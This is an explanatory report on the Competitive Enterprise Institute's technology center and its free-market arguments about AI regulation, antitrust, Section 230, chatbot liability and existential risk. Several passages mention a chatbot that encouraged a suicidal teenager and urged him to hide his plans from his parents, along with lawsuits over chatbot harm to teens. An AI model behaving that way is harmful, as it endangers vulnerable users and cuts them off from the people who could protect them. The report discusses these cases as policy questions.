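# The Competitive Enterprise Institute's Center for Technology and Innovation and its work on AI

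## What is the Center, and who writes about AI there?

The Center for Technology and Innovation is the technology-policy unit of the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, D.C. Its authors write about competition law, online speech, telecommunications, medicine and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. On AI they mostly argue for light regulation, and CEI has recently opposed government partnerships with AI companies. The Center is very small, and several people who have written about AI for CEI work elsewhere in the institute or have left it.

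### The institute and its aim

Fred L. Smith Jr. founded CEI in 1984 and was its president until 2013. Kent Lassman, now president and chief executive, has a background in technology policy. CEI says he advised the telecommunications task force of the American Legislative Exchange Council, an association of mostly conservative state legislators, from 2001 to 2006. CEI describes its mission as reforming "America's unaccountable regulatory state", and regulation is the common theme of its work on subjects as different as climate, banking, labor law and the internet.

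According to InfluenceWatch, the conservative Capital Research Center's website about advocacy groups, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) has five centers. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, lists the Center for Technology and Innovation among CEI's programs, alongside one for energy and environment. CEI's own website divides innovation into health care, tech and telecom, and transportation, so AI is grouped with topics such as drug pricing and freight rail.

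That share grew during 2026. In February the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) displayed three studies on the Center's page, two about medicines and one about telephone subsidies. By early July CEI had added one on AI, and by mid-October two of the three studies displayed were about AI.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute says the Center's staff aim to convince citizens and officials that "innovation tends to make the world safer, healthier, and happier" and that government rules usually do the opposite. The staff believe market discipline is better than regulatory intervention, and they want to keep regulators away from new industries.

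This view rests on an old argument in free-market economics. Nobody knows in advance which uses of a new technology will turn out well. In a market, many firms try different things, customers abandon the bad products, and courts enforce contracts and property rights. A regulator has to decide earlier and with less knowledge, and a mistaken rule binds everyone at once. The harm is also hard to see, since nobody misses a product that never went on sale. Another concern is regulatory capture, in which a regulator's rules come to suit the firms it regulates. A large company can afford lawyers and compliance staff that a start-up cannot, so it may come to like rules that keep start-ups out.

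The Center still sees a role for law. In its statement, it names property rights and contract as institutions that free markets cannot work without. But the word "tends" matters because a generalization across many industries leaves open whether a particular technology is an exception. Market discipline is also weakest where the harm falls on people who neither bought nor sold the product.

CEI is on the American right, but it does not always side with Republican administrations. According to Wikiwand's copy of the Wikipedia article *Competitive Enterprise Institute*, CEI sat on the advisory board of Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's plan for a Republican administration, from June 2022 to March 2024. When President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI in 2026, CEI put out a press release that praised the order's attention to innovation but warned that it left room for overreach.

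### Budget and donors

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so donations to it are tax-deductible. In its statement on research independence, CEI describes its donors as individuals, businesses and foundations that share its values. It also says there that it takes no government funding and that its policy experts direct its work independently. CEI has no endowment, according to its appeal to donors, so it depends on what it can raise each year.

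CEI's income is modest. InfluenceWatch reports contributions of $7.1 million for 2018, and Wikiwand reports revenue of $8.84 million and expenses of $8.63 million for 2024. The available figures on types of donor are old. *Competitive Enterprise Institute*, an entry in a guide by the Society of Environmental Journalists, cites a 2004 CEI program that listed foundations as the source of 52 percent of revenue and corporations as the source of 31 percent. CEI did not identify individual donors in the program.

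Some of CEI's donors are still publicly known. According to InfluenceWatch, the Lynde and Harry Bradley Foundation, a conservative grant-maker, had given CEI about $2.28 million by 2016, and CEI reported $71,789 in 2018 from a training program of the Charles Koch Institute. ExxonMobil was a large donor until 2006. InfluenceWatch puts its gifts at about $2 million over seven years. DeSmog is critical of CEI's climate work, and its profile *Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI)* lists at least $2.1 million from ExxonMobil since 1997.

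Donations from technology companies are harder to trace. In its statement, CEI says its donors include businesses but does not name them. The figures above do not link any donation to a specific AI study.

### From technology studies to the Center

Clyde Wayne Crews was CEI's vice president for policy and director of technology studies when he appeared before the House Committee on Science and Technology in March 2010. *The Future of Manufacturing* (Crews, 2010) addresses what the federal government should do to support innovation by American manufacturers. This is a question of industrial policy, meaning government steering of an industry through subsidies, procurement, partnerships or targeted rules. Crews returned to the question sixteen years later, this time for the AI industry.

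An undated biography in Cato Unbound, an online journal of the libertarian Cato Institute, lists Ryan Radia, a colleague from the same program, as associate director of technology studies. Radia worked on privacy, intellectual property, competition policy and electronic speech. Besides defending companies from rules, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) was wary of the government's own use of technology before it took an interest in AI. In October 2011 it announced that Smith would join Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, at a press conference on privacy reform, and CEI's archive from those years has several items on coalitions against warrantless electronic tracking by government.

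It is unclear, even from CEI's public biographies, when "technology studies" became the Center for Technology and Innovation. Biographies of Jessica Melugin, the Center's best-known director, do show roughly how her role and subjects changed. The Foundation for Economic Education's undated *Jessica Melugin* describes her as the Center's associate director and lists her subjects as electronic commerce, internet taxation, net neutrality and antitrust. Antitrust is the law against monopolies, anticompetitive agreements and mergers that harm competition; Melugin had written her undergraduate thesis on its development up to the Microsoft trial. A later biography, the International Center for Law & Economics' *Jessica Melugin*, lists her as director and adds privacy and social media content to her subjects. AI appears only in her most recent CEI biography.

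By then she also usually spoke for CEI on Section 230, the 1996 US law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. She held an outside fellowship in competition policy from the Innovators Network Foundation, and in July 2025 she wrote "Current Antitrust Actions Endanger America's AI Edge" for the Civitas Institute's *Jessica Melugin* page.

Melugin has since left the post. CEI still listed her as director in October and early November 2026, but by early December it had changed her biography to say she "was" the director. The biography gives no leaving date or new employer, and no record of a successor could be found. CEI is slow to update its pages, as the case of James Broughel shows, so she may have left while it still listed her as director.

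### The other authors

Alex Reinauer is a research fellow at the Center who works on technology policy and antitrust. He has a law degree from Hofstra University, where he was a managing editor of the labor and employment law journal. Most of the items that the Competitive Enterprise Institute lists under his name concern mergers, the Federal Trade Commission, the right to repair, and children's safety online. He was still writing mostly about these subjects in the autumn of 2026, when the Institute published *New Mexico's infinite money glitch*. In it, he criticized a $25 billion penalty that a state court had imposed on Meta over its public statements about content moderation and data practices.

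Reinauer writes about AI mainly in the context of products. In one post, he attacks a California bill on wearable recording devices such as smart glasses, arguing that precautionary rules could threaten the future of wearable AI. State bills like this are why preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same subject, keeps coming up in American debates about AI, since a company that sells the same glasses nationwide would rather follow one rule than a different one in each state.

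Broughel is an economist with a doctorate from George Mason University. He came to CEI from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at the same university. At Mercatus he helped develop State RegData, a tool for comparing how heavily American states regulate. CEI announced him as a senior fellow for "innovation and dynamism". In his main CEI study on AI, *Rules for Robots*, he examines when the technology needs rules at all.

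By August 2025 Broughel had become a senior advisor at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. The institute's *James Broughel* describes the CEI fellowship as something he did "previously". CEI still listed him as an adjunct fellow on the Center's page in February and July 2026, and as a senior fellow on its general staff list in June 2026. By October he was no longer on the Center's page, and in November CEI also referred to his role there in the past tense. He probably gave up the senior fellowship in mid-2025 and kept a looser tie for about a year. The newest items on his CEI page date from mid-2025 and cover energy permits and regulatory reform.

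Crews has stayed the longest. He is the Fred L. Smith Fellow in Regulatory Studies, a title he already held in July 2024, according to a witness biography (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024). An earlier biography, *Clyde Wayne Crews*, from the radio program Wilkow Majority, where he was a guest, lists him as vice president for policy and senior fellow. He is best known for *Ten Thousand Commandments*, an annual survey of federal regulation. CEI lists him among the Center's scholars, but it also lists Lassman and Smith, so being listed does not show that someone works for the Center.

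Crews wrote CEI's largest recent study of AI, *Welcome to the Machine* (2026), which treats government as a greater danger than the technology. He grants that the technology has dangers too, including a loss of alignment. In AI research, alignment means making a system pursue the goals its designers intend. Many people worry about alignment because they see its failure as an existential risk, meaning one that threatens humanity's survival or could permanently ruin its prospects.

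Another author, CEI research fellow Sean Higgins, comes from labor policy. *Don't Panic* (Higgins, 2026) disputes the fear that AI will destroy jobs. It begins with farming, which employed most people a century and a half ago. Machines and better methods then removed most of that labor, and mass unemployment did not follow. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's press release, *Report dispels AI jobs doomsday fears*, Higgins adds that labor-saving inventions in one industry can create jobs in related ones. The history is sound, but it concerns employment in the whole economy over generations. It offers little evidence about how workers fare when their occupation shrinks within a few years, or about a technology that can also learn the new jobs.

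With Melugin gone, Reinauer is the only research fellow in technology policy on the Center's list. The only other specialist listed is Brian Rankin, an adjunct fellow in telecommunications. The two AI studies the Center displayed in October 2026 are by Crews and Higgins, who belong to other programs.

### Studies, comments, columns and a video

CEI wants to reach officials, journalists and the general public, and it writes differently for each. Its studies are its longest pieces, and the ones in which an author has to set out evidence. They are best suited to legislators' staff and reporters. Higgins's study appeared as number 311 in a series called OnPoint.

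Regulatory comments have a narrower audience, the officials of a federal agency that has invited public responses to a question or a draft rule. CEI filed one in response to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's request for ideas on AI regulatory reform, and another on the Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy on personalized pricing. Testimony serves the same purpose in Congress. Forbes (2025) posted a video from April of that year in which Representative Scott Fitzgerald, a Wisconsin Republican, questions Melugin about the consequences of over-regulating AI at a House Judiciary Committee hearing.

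CEI also uses op-eds to reach a wider audience. In *The Modesto Bee*, a newspaper in California's Central Valley, Melugin described how AI is already improving lives and claimed that leading models double their capabilities every four months. CEI also placed a piece called "The government has no business in AI" in the *Washington Examiner*, which has a conservative and more political readership. Broughel had a regular column in *Forbes*, where he could reach business readers. Higgins wrote in a local newspaper around Labor Day that investors should be free to risk their own money on AI, that taxpayers' money should be kept out of it, and that regulation should stay light until people understand the technology better. He also assured readers that there would still be jobs.

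*Senator Hawley's AI Concerns Are Legitimate But His Government-First Conclusions Are Wrong*, an account of a radio interview by Chicago's Morning Answer, covers Melugin's response to Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri. Hawley wanted technology companies to have binding legal duties covering household electricity rates and data centers' power supply and water use. He had also told the story of a suicidal teenager whom a chatbot encouraged. Melugin called such concerns real and the questions legitimate, but she disagreed with Hawley about who should answer them.

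CEI has two podcasts, *Free the Economy* and *How the World Works*. Kevin D. Williamson, CEI's writer in residence, hosted Melugin on *How the World Works*. Early in 2026 CEI released a video, "Who Will Write the Future?", about the rapid rise of AI and the policy choices facing the United States.

CEI says it "punches above its weight" in technology policy because of its coalitions, its contacts with reporters and its visits to Capitol Hill. *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post* have quoted its staff. These quotations are evidence of access, but showing influence would require a bill or rule that changed because of CEI's work.

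## How did work on antitrust and online speech lead to AI?

The Center's authors came to AI through their work on the big technology platforms. For years they had argued that regulators should mostly leave companies such as Google and Meta alone on both competition and online speech. When those companies began to build AI models, the authors applied the same arguments to the models. In 2026 they still wrote about antitrust and online speech more often than about AI.

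### From platforms to models

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Terrible Tech 2.0*, a survey of technology bills from about 2020, mentions AI in passing. It complains that both parties want to control the internet, its algorithms and AI, then covers Section 230, antitrust and privacy.

Two later studies made arguments that came back in the debate about AI. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Don't Confuse the Platform with the Train*, probably from 2022, Dan Greenberg and Melugin opposed treating social media companies as common carriers. A common carrier, such as a railroad or a phone company, must serve everyone on the same terms. Some conservatives wanted Facebook and Twitter to have the same duty because they thought the platforms were suppressing conservative views. Greenberg and Melugin answered that a phone company only passes messages along, while a platform chooses what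 to carry, and that the First Amendment protects that choice.

Reinauer's 2022 study for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, *Terrible Tech Bills from the 117th Congress*, criticized bills aimed at the largest platforms. One would have stopped them from buying current or potential competitors. Reinauer argued that start-up founders are most likely to be paid for their work by selling the company, and quoted an entrepreneur's estimate that ten times as many start-ups are bought as go public. He also warned that an agency can find a monopoly almost anywhere if it defines the market narrowly enough.

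AI became a subject of its own in August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT. In *We need to avoid a ‘ready, fire, aim!’ approach to AI regulation*, Melugin (2023) argued that before officials regulate, they should prove an actual market failure and check that the costs do not exceed the benefits. She counted 435 federal regulatory agencies and found it hard to believe that none of them could handle a problem with AI. She thought a new AI agency could not know enough about a technology used in so many industries.

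She addressed existential risk briefly, writing that there was no need for immediate concern yet and that people would presumably know more about safeguards by the time there was. This is the weakest step in the op-ed, because safeguards have to be in place before the danger arises, and she gives no reason to expect that they will be.

### The House testimony of April 2025

Melugin made her main argument about AI and antitrust on April 2, 2025, in *Jessica Melugin Testimony before House Judiciary Subcommittee on the Administrative State*. She said that both parties want to keep the United States ahead in AI and that government overreach is the biggest threat to that goal. In her view, the overreach came from antitrust and from the growing number of state AI laws, which she asked Congress to preempt.

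She first applied the Center's usual argument, that regulators lack foresight, to antitrust in fast-moving markets, citing the cases against IBM and Microsoft. The government dropped its suit against IBM after 13 years, and she said innovation elsewhere in the market had largely made the charges against Microsoft moot.

A lawsuit can change how a company behaves even when the final judgment comes late, and this may have happened in both cases. IBM announced in 1969, the year the suit began, that it would price software separately from its computers, and an independent software industry grew up afterwards. How much the suit contributed is disputed. In 2001, an appeals court upheld the central finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained a monopoly, and some observers think the litigation made the company more cautious toward young rivals such as Google.

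Melugin also said that AI needs both large firms with money for research and small ones that move quickly. Early investors often back a small firm because a large one may later buy it, so she argued that hostility to mergers deprives start-ups of funding. Reinauer had made the same argument in 2022, and Melugin applied it to AI. The argument is plausible, but the company willing to pay the most for a start-up is sometimes the one the start-up threatens, because it is also paying to protect its existing profits. A rule against only those purchases would lower the price some founders get but still let other buyers bid.

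She also wanted enforcers to return to the consumer welfare standard, which limits antitrust action to cases of harm to consumers, such as higher prices, lower quality or less innovation. She called antitrust the wrong tool for any other problem AI might cause. As a warning, she pointed to Europe, which regulates technology more heavily and had none of the world's ten largest technology firms, while the United States had eight. She had made the same comparison in 2023. It is suggestive at best, because Europe also has different capital markets and more languages and legal systems for a young company to deal with.

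Finally, there was evidence that AI was already competitive. OpenAI, a newcomer, had the most widely used language model. The technology giants planned to spend more than $300 billion on AI that year, which Melugin said was not how entrenched monopolists behave. Open-source models let small developers build on work that others had paid for.

### Does heavy spending show competition?

Less than three months earlier, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had expressed more concern in a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In these deals, the cloud company gives the AI developer money and computing power. In return, it may get a stake in the developer or a share of its revenue, and the developer commits to spending much of the money on the investor's cloud. The staff warned that these deals could restrict other developers'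 access to computing power and skilled engineers, make it harder for a developer to switch clouds, and give the cloud company sensitive information that its rivals lack.

The study complicates Melugin's best example, OpenAI, which was a newcomer but grew with the money and servers of one of the largest established companies.

Andrew Ferguson, then a Republican commissioner, dissented from the section on possible harms, and his colleague Melissa Holyoak joined him. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2025) quotes his view that the study's "limited, brief nature" should rule out broad conclusions about the industry. That is a fair objection to forecasts drawn from three partnerships, but it applies equally to Melugin's conclusion that competition in AI is strong, which she supported with three facts in one paragraph.

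The spending could be a sign of competition or a barrier to it. A monopolist with captive customers has little reason to invest hundreds of billions of dollars, which suggests that these firms are afraid of losing to rivals. But if a competitive model costs billions to develop, companies without a rich owner or partner can't enter the market. Better evidence would be whether prices fall, market shares change, and newcomers succeed without an incumbent's backing.

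Some evidence of this kind came from another witness at the hearing, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. In *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, Chilson (2025) reported that prices for access to AI models were falling, that 11 developers had reached the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2024, and that Amazon's share of the cloud market had slipped from 33 to 30 percent. He also pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built powerful models with unusual efficiency. His evidence of competition is good for models but weaker for the chips and cloud services they depend on. He acknowledged that Nvidia dominated AI chips, which he attributed to its early innovation, and two of the cloud companies gaining on Amazon were Microsoft and Google.

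These figures are from 2024 and early 2025, too old to show how concentrated AI is in late 2026. A blog post by Melugin, listed by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, concerns the European Commission's more recent preliminary decision to designate the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large digital platforms. The decision suggests that the Commission considers the two companies entrenched in cloud computing, but it does not measure competition among AI models. A single figure for "the AI market" would mean little, because chips, cloud computing, models and applications have different leaders.

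### The merger index

American antitrust agencies measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, while a hundred equally sized firms score 100.

Suppose six firms have shares of 25, 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent. The index is 625 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 + 25 = 2,000. Now the firms with 15 and 5 percent merge. Before the merger they contributed 225 + 25 = 250, and together they contribute 20² = 400, so the index rises by 150, to 2,150. (The rise is always twice the product of the two shares.)

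Whether the agencies presume that this merger is harmful depends on the year of their guidelines:

| Guidelines | Index after the merger | Rise in the index | Is this merger presumed harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | above 2,500 | more than 200 | No |
| 2023 | above 1,800 | more than 100 | Yes |

Under both versions, the companies can rebut the presumption with evidence. Under the 2010 version, officials could still investigate this merger, but they had to build their case without the presumption.

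In comments dated October 27, 2025, and signed by Reinauer and Melugin, CEI criticized the change. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked which federal rules were holding back AI. CEI argued briefly for preemption, then devoted most of its answer to antitrust. It said that neither case law nor established economic theory supported the lower thresholds. It also quoted Melugin's earlier argument that the agencies were treating concentration as always harmful and would therefore block more mergers that help consumers. CEI feared that AI start-ups would find it harder to raise money if selling to a larger firm became riskier.

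The thresholds are older than this complaint suggests. The agencies used 1,800 and 100 in their guidelines from 1982 until 2010, and in 1963 the Supreme Court accepted a presumption against mergers that produce a firm with an undue share of a concentrated market. CEI's point about prediction is stronger, since AI changes so fast that this year's market shares are a poor guide to next year's. The index also misses much of what worried the FTC's staff. When a cloud company invests in a model developer that does not compete with it, the index does not change, because the two companies have no shares in the same market to combine.

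CEI had hoped for more from the Trump administration. On February 18, 2025, Ferguson, by then the FTC's chairman, announced that the 2023 guidelines would stay in effect. They still applied that October, when CEI asked the agencies to review them.

In December 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors without replacing them. CEI asked for new ones, with public hearings and a 90-day comment period, citing AI safety as one reason. A 2014 policy statement reassures companies that they may share information about cybersecurity threats, but CEI considers it too narrow for AI safety. If CEI is right, a company that finds a dangerous flaw in its model might hesitate to work on it with a rival for fear of an antitrust case. New guidelines could therefore help safety work as well as business. The agencies have since asked for public comment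 on new guidelines, and CEI lists a reply by Reinauer.

### Who answers for what a chatbot writes?

Section 230 came out of two court cases. In 1991 a court found the online service CompuServe not liable for posts in its forums, largely because there was no evidence that it knew about them. In 1995 another court held its competitor Prodigy liable for users' posts because it moderated them. A service therefore ran less risk of liability if it didn't review posts, a problem that Greenberg and Melugin call the moderator's dilemma. Congress removed this problem in 1996 by establishing that no online service counts as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider".

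The word "another" makes chatbots a difficult case because the company's model composes the answer to a user's question. Greenberg and Melugin themselves distinguish between messages that outsiders produce and messages that a business produces itself, and Section 230 covers only the first kind. Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman who co-wrote the law, said in 2023 that it would be no defense for content that ChatGPT creates, according to Reason's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. Fortune (2025) quotes a similar opinion, with the caution that no court had definitively settled the matter.

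The best argument on the other side is that a model recombines other people's writing at a user's request. This is somewhat persuasive when a chatbot reproduces a passage from a web page, much as a search engine would, but much less so when it writes advice for one person in distress.

By October 2025, families had filed six lawsuits over harm to teenagers from such conversations, mainly against the developers Character.AI and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025). Hawley had tried in 2023 to exclude generative AI from Section 230, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill. Hawley's GUARD Act of 2025 would go further and make AI companies keep everyone under 18 away from chatbots that hold open-ended conversations, according to Techdirt's *Don’t Ban Kids From Using Chatbots*.

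When Melugin answered Hawley in June 2026, she concentrated on age verification, the most common proposal, rather than Section 230, at least in the summary by Chicago's Morning Answer. To keep children out, a company has to check adults too, so it would collect identity data from nearly every American who uses a chatbot. Criminals would want that data, and she thought the requirement probably also violated the First Amendment. She trusted companies to act responsibly because their customers expect it, and cited Anthropic, which had given about 200 organizations early access to a new model so they could find weaknesses in their own systems. She relied most on parents, who know their own child and already have controls on phones and other devices.

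Her point about age checks is strong, but it applies to only one proposal. A state can make companies liable for harm without requiring users to show identification. Hanson (2026) reported in *Citizens Group Says 25 States Are Eyeing AI Chatbot Laws* that 25 states were considering civil liability for companies that fail to protect chatbot users, and that three more had already enacted protections.

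Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued against immunity before a Senate committee in March 2026. He said that Congress passed Section 230 to solve a narrow problem and that the law went on to enable unchecked harms. The group quotes him as saying that broad immunities for new industries age worst "for the people least able to protect themselves".

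Melugin's premises are an even better argument for liability. If nobody can foresee how AI will develop, there is good reason to wait for an actual injury and let a court examine it. Liability works this way, and it requires no forecast or new agency. It also gives companies a financial reason to take care where customer pressure is weak, as it is when the customer is a lonely child. Parents cannot always protect the child. In the case Hawley described, the chatbot had urged the boy to hide his plans from his parents.

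Liability also has drawbacks. It is hard to prove what caused a suicide, and a company afraid of lawsuits might program its chatbot to end any conversation about despair, including helpful ones. Melugin has made a similar point about a 2018 law that narrowed Section 230 to fight sex trafficking. Reinauer quotes her as saying that websites dropped anything questionable and that sex workers went back to the streets, where they were often in more danger. These problems are a reason to define the company's duty narrowly, for instance as reasonable care once a user has mentioned suicide, but not to reject the duty altogether.

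The First Amendment may limit all such laws, but free-market and conservative writers disagree about how far. Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* that most current proposals, including bans on AI companions for minors, restrict speech because of its content. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn law, and Barthold thinks the proposals would fail. Thayer (2026) takes the opposite view in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, written for the America First Policy Institute, where Broughel now works. Thayer compares chatbots to interactive services that respond to one user at a time and thinks they have much weaker protection than social media.

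### Platforms, children and smart glasses in 2026

Courts are also linking the Center's older work on social media to chatbots. New Mexico sued Meta over harm to children and, to get around Section 230, challenged the design of its products rather than users' posts. The state won a $375 million jury verdict in March 2026. In August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and change its platforms, according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*. The required changes include safeguards for AI chatbots. If claims about design can get around Section 230 for social media, they may also do so for chatbots, regardless of who courts decide writes the answers.

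The $25 billion judgment that Reinauer criticized came from a separate New Mexico case about privacy. Jurors had found more than 43 million violations of state consumer law, and at up to $5,000 each, the penalty could have reached $219 billion before the judge reduced it, according to Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*. Meta was liable for its own public statements, so Section 230 gave it little protection. Meta's chief legal officer called the suit a tax on speech, according to Schuettler (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, and Reinauer's post is subtitled "Cashing in on the First Amendment". It is reasonable to criticize the size of the penalty, but the free-speech objection is harder to sustain if the statements misled customers about a product, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech.

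Reinauer and Melugin also still opposed the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which Reinauer had described as central to Congress's antitrust agenda in 2022. The bill would restrict self-preferencing, in which a platform favors its own products over competitors' products. Senators Chuck Grassley and Amy Klobuchar reintroduced it in June 2026, and Hawley was among the sponsors. Reason's *A New Bipartisan Bill Promises Innovation and Choice. It Will Deliver Neither* (2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft as the companies it would cover. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *AICOA’s heavy-handed approach would harm consumers, stifle innovation, and degrade security*, Reinauer called the bill "guilty until proven innocent", and Melugin again pointed to Europe's poor results. Both also wrote about child-safety bills that year, Melugin on the KIDS Act after the House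 passed it and Reinauer on the Kids Online Safety Act.

Reinauer's most direct writing on AI is about smart glasses. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Out, damned spot! Precautionary regulation could threaten the future of wearable AI* discusses California's Senate Bill 1130, which had passed both chambers and was awaiting the governor's decision when he wrote. The bill would make it a misdemeanor to use the glasses to record people without their consent in parts of a business where they reasonably expect privacy. The glasses would need a clear recording signal, and anyone who disabled it could face a $1,500 fine and a year in jail, even if they hadn't misused the device.

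He objected that the same recording made with a phone would not violate the bill, so the bill regulates a technology instead of a harm. Wiretapping, eavesdropping and voyeurism are already illegal in California. He also said vague rules might delay products such as glasses that read menus to blind people, caption speech for deaf people or remind people with memory problems what to do next.

The comparison with phones overlooks a difference that the bill's supporters stress. *SB 1130* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that smart glasses closely resemble ordinary eyewear. People can usually see a phone pointed at them and object or walk away, but with glasses they may have only the recording light to alert them. Reinauer accepts that the light is important for bystanders and trusts manufacturers to keep it to protect their reputations.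 His objection to jailing someone who disables the light but records nobody is stronger, and lawmakers could address it by reducing the penalty while keeping the light mandatory.

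## How does James Broughel decide whether AI should be regulated?

James Broughel thinks that before officials regulate AI, they should prove that a problem exists and then compare several remedies, including doing nothing. He set out this approach in *Rules for Robots*, which the Competitive Enterprise Institute published in October 2023, while he was a senior fellow there. Melugin had made a shorter version of the case two months earlier. Both criticize what they call "ready, fire, aim" regulation, a phrase Broughel credits to William Reilly, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency.

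Broughel recommends four steps for ordinary risks, such as fraud or biased software. For existential risk, he adds questions that CEI's founder, Fred Smith, asked about climate change in 1997.

### The four steps

Broughel's steps are to demonstrate a problem, define the desired outcome, list alternative solutions and rank them. He took them from federal practice, mainly President Clinton's 1993 executive order on regulation and Circular A-4, a 2003 guide from the White House budget office on how agencies should analyze their rules. He wants Congress to follow them too, because a vague law leaves the hard questions to an agency.

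The problem should normally be a market failure, which Broughel defines as a need that goes unmet, typically because people lack information or cannot act together, even though someone could meet it at an acceptable price. Officials need evidence, beyond a few striking cases, that the failure is real and widespread. They also need a theory of what causes it and evidence for that theory.

One of his examples is a facial recognition system that misidentifies people of one race more often than others. Auditors could correct the mistakes by hand, but Broughel compares this to mopping the floor under a leaky roof. If the developer trained the system on data that represented some groups poorly, the remedy is better data. He warns that the cause may also be an existing regulation, such as a licensing rule that keeps competitors out.

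Broughel defines market failure more narrowly than his own source, Circular A-4, which begins its list of market failures with externalities, the costs or benefits for people outside a transaction. When police arrest a man because of a false match, he is harmed by software he didn't buy. Broughel's definition focuses on customers rather than bystanders, though it can be stretched to cover this man, since he would gladly have paid for a more accurate system but had no way to do so.

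Broughel thinks that once officials have shown that a problem exists, they should define success in measurable terms and choose the data and interim milestones in advance. For facial recognition, the goal might be similar error rates for every group by a certain date. He prefers such goals to rules about which technology a company must use.

He complains that regulators often analyze only the solution they have already chosen. For the safety of driverless cars he lists nine alternatives:

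- no action, which is also the baseline for judging everything else
- an industry body that sets and enforces standards for its members
- mandatory testing before deployment
- voluntary testing guidelines
- strict maintenance and upgrade schedules
- minimum standards of performance
- laws on liability for accidents
- a federal database of incidents
- an industry database of incidents

Broughel thinks an agency that compared only different kinds of mandatory testing would be considering too few options. He also prefers performance standards to design standards. For instance, a rule could require a car to recognize pedestrians with a certain accuracy without requiring lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers.

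Broughel offers three ways to rank the alternatives, which invented numbers for the driverless cars can illustrate. Suppose mandatory testing costs $200 million and prevents 40 deaths. Cost-effectiveness analysis gives the cost per death prevented, here $5 million, which officials can compare with the figure for another rule. Cost-benefit analysis also puts a dollar value on the result. At $10 million per life, the benefit is $400 million, twice the cost. Risk-risk analysis compares the dangers a rule removes with those it creates. If testing delays cars that would have prevented 50 other deaths, the rule results in ten more deaths overall. The rule passed the cost-benefit test above, but that calculation left out the delay.

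### Why resilience becomes the default

Cost-benefit analysis works badly for existential risk, because almost any expense can seem worthwhile for a small chance of saving humanity. In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel therefore turns to the last chapter of a 1997 CEI book on the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit industrialized countries' greenhouse gas emissions. In that chapter, Smith divided the matter into scientific, economic and political questions.

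Broughel applies them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of activities. Is AGI feasible, and if so, when? Would the risk be existential, moderate or benign? Could policy achieve the desired outcome, and at what cost? Only then should officials choose between prevention, which relies on rules that stop a harm in advance, and resilience, which relies on wealth and market adaptation to help society cope. Broughel calls these two "insurance options". The answers produce eight scenarios:

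| Is AGI feasible? | How bad is the risk? | Can policy achieve the outcome? | Broughel's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | Resilience |
| Yes | Existential | No | Resilience |
| Yes | Existential | At high cost | Either |
| Yes | Existential | At low cost | Either |
| Yes | Moderate | No | Resilience |
| Yes | Moderate | At high cost | Either |
| Yes | Moderate | At low cost | Either |
| Yes | Benign | No policy needed | Resilience |

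Resilience is the better choice in four of the eight scenarios, and either resilience or prevention may be best in the other four. Broughel concludes that resilience should be the default.

The number of scenarios that favor resilience is a poor reason to prefer it. In two of the four, there is no danger because AGI is impossible or harmless, and in the other two no policy works. These cases show only that useless prevention should be avoided. Broughel leaves the choice open wherever there is a real danger and a workable remedy, which is where officials need help. The count also depends on how he drew the table. If he had divided moderate risks into serious and mild ones, resilience would be the choice in five of eleven scenarios.

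A bigger problem is that counting scenarios ignores how likely each one is and how much is at stake. Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000, and prevention would halve that loss but costs 10 whether or not the disaster happens. If the probability of disaster is p, prevention saves 500p on average, so it is worthwhile only when p is above 2 percent. Society would spend 10 to save an expected 5 if p were 1 percent, and an expected 50 if p were 10 percent. Both cases belong in the same row of the table, even though prevention is worthwhile only in the second.

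Broughel's first reply to this kind of calculation is that it is vulnerable to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's story, an unarmed mugger persuades the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him a reward so enormous that even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth the money. If the loss in the example rises to 1,000,000, prevention is worthwhile at any probability above one in 50,000, and with a large enough loss, almost any probability would justify it. Broughel would instead set the calculation aside and ask for evidence that the problem exists and that the solution works.

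This is a good answer to someone who invents a one-in-a-billion catastrophe and demands a ban, but it is much weaker against a danger with a probability of a few percent. People reasonably insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that in any given year.

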